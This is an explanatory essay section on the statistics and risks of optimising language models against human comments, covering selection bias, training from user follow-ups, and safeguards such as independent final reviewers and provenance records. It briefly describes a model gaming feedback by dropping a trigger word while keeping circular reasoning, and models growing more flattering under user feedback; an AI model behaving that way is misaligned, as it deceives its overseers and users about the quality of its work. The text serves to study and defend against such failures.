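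### Choosing without numbers is still optimisation

Suppose a developer has eight versions of a model and releases the one with the most favourable comments. She has still picked the highest of eight noisy judgements, even if she never writes down a score.

Ratings make the effect easy to calculate. Assume the same independent bell curves for true quality and rating error as in the earlier choice among 16 answers, each centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A rating is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of eight draws from a standard bell curve is 1.42 on average, so the highest rating is

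1.42 × √2 = 2.01.

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the gap between the chosen version's rating and the mean. The version's true quality is about 1.0 above the mean, and its rating is about 1.0 too high.

| Versions to choose from | True quality of the chosen version | Amount by which its rating is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
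| 50 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The chosen version is better than a random one, but the judgements used to choose it also overstate how good it is. Comments would have the same effect if the developer's overall impression from reading them were as noisy as these ratings.

Training on comments applies selection too. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used the token method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* with users' follow-up messages as the feedback. These conversations contained no ratings, and the researchers trained no reward model. Yet they show that, under idealised assumptions, the change in an answer's log probability after the user's message is

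r − log Z,

where r is the reward that the user implicitly assigns to the answer and Z is a normalising term. The method can therefore act as if it were maximising a reward that nobody has written down.

In one experiment, they simulated a user who liked short, casual answers and trained a model on that user's replies. After 50 interactions, an AI judge with the user's preferences chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's more than 85% of the time. In another test, they reversed the preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its style. A real user who rewards flattery could presumably make a model more flattering in the same way. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself tell benign feedback from attempts to make a model unsafe.

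Goodhart's law therefore applies to comments as well as scores. If raters complain about circular reasoning only when they see the word "because", a model can avoid complaints by dropping the word and keeping the circular reasoning. The main advantage of comments is that they give a developer more information for finding the real fault.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is to use different raters and different items for diagnosis and final review. In the eight-version example, new raters with independent errors would rate the chosen version at about 1.0 on average instead of the exaggerated 2.0. If half the error variance came from a bias shared by both groups, the new raters would still rate it at about 1.5, so the housing lawyers suggested earlier would be better final reviewers than more crowdworkers.

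Direct evidence supports separating the items. In GEPA's final test, a prompt that had done well on validation performed worse than the original. In the earlier experiments with medical checklists, separate criteria revealed a decline that the training score did not show. But these evaluations were mostly automatic, so the advantage of using separate groups of human commenters is still only an inference.

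The developer should also limit how many times she revises a model and submits it to the same review. Suppose reviewers have a 10% chance of missing a fault and passing the model. If she makes only superficial changes and submits it up to eight times, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, assuming the reviewers' mistakes are independent each time. Earlier experiments that optimised answers against reward models show that heavier selection can do harm, but none of the studies here tested a limit on repeated reviews using comments. The right limit depends on how noisy the judgements are, so researchers would have to determine it for each review.

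A fix to the cause of a problem is harder to verify than a fix to the wording. After revising the model, the developer could give it two versions of the same lease, one that accepts notice by email and one that requires a letter. If the model outputs that the email is valid under both, its reasoning still assumes the conclusion, however well the trace reads. Intervention tests of this kind exist, but the studies here didn't test whether using them routinely makes training on comments safer.

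She also needs to record which comments, raters and items influenced each prompt, training set and choice of version. Developers can't rely on memory or stated policy for this. OpenAI, for example, discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces. For each comment, the record could include the output it concerned, the change it led to and whether anyone used it to select a model. Someone planning a final review could then exclude leases that had already shaped the model. The case for this safeguard also rests on reasoning, not on an experiment comparing projects that kept such records with projects that didn't.

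### What comments cost

Comments take longer to use than ratings because somebody has to read them. At 30 seconds each, reading 5,000 comments once would take about 42 hours, before any sorting or checking. The 2023 summary project spent $40,000 on data collection and human evaluation, or $8 per training example. That money also paid for a comparison and an ideal summary of each post, so the figure doesn't show what a comment alone would cost.

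Comments also cover faults unevenly. A rater who reports only the most important fault, as in that project, leaves out the others. Suppose 30% of lease traces contain a circular step, but half of those also contain a wrong date that raters consider worse. Raters will then mention circular reasoning on only 15% of traces. If the developer fixes the dates, that figure will rise to 30%, although the reasoning is no worse. A short checklist of known faults alongside the open comment would avoid this problem, provided raters answered every item.

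Comments from ordinary users are patchier still. Kleine Buening and colleagues' main experiment used a curated dataset containing only about 3% of the original conversations, chosen because they showed signs of feedback such as complaints or requests for corrections. About 6,000 of its 20,000 conversations had no follow-up message, so they couldn't be used for training. Silence could mean that a user was satisfied, gave up or didn't notice a mistake, so developers shouldn't treat it as approval.

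People may also group the same comments differently. One reader could file "the third step assumes what it sets out to prove" under faulty logic, and another under missing legal information. Both are defensible, but the first would lead the developer to change how the model reasons, and the second to give it the relevant law. The studies of written feedback described here didn't measure how often readers disagree about grouping. The developer can find out by having two people independently group the same 50 comments, allowing each comment to belong to more than one group. If their groups differ, the two people should reread the traces before anyone changes the model, because the comments alone may not be enough to identify the right cause.
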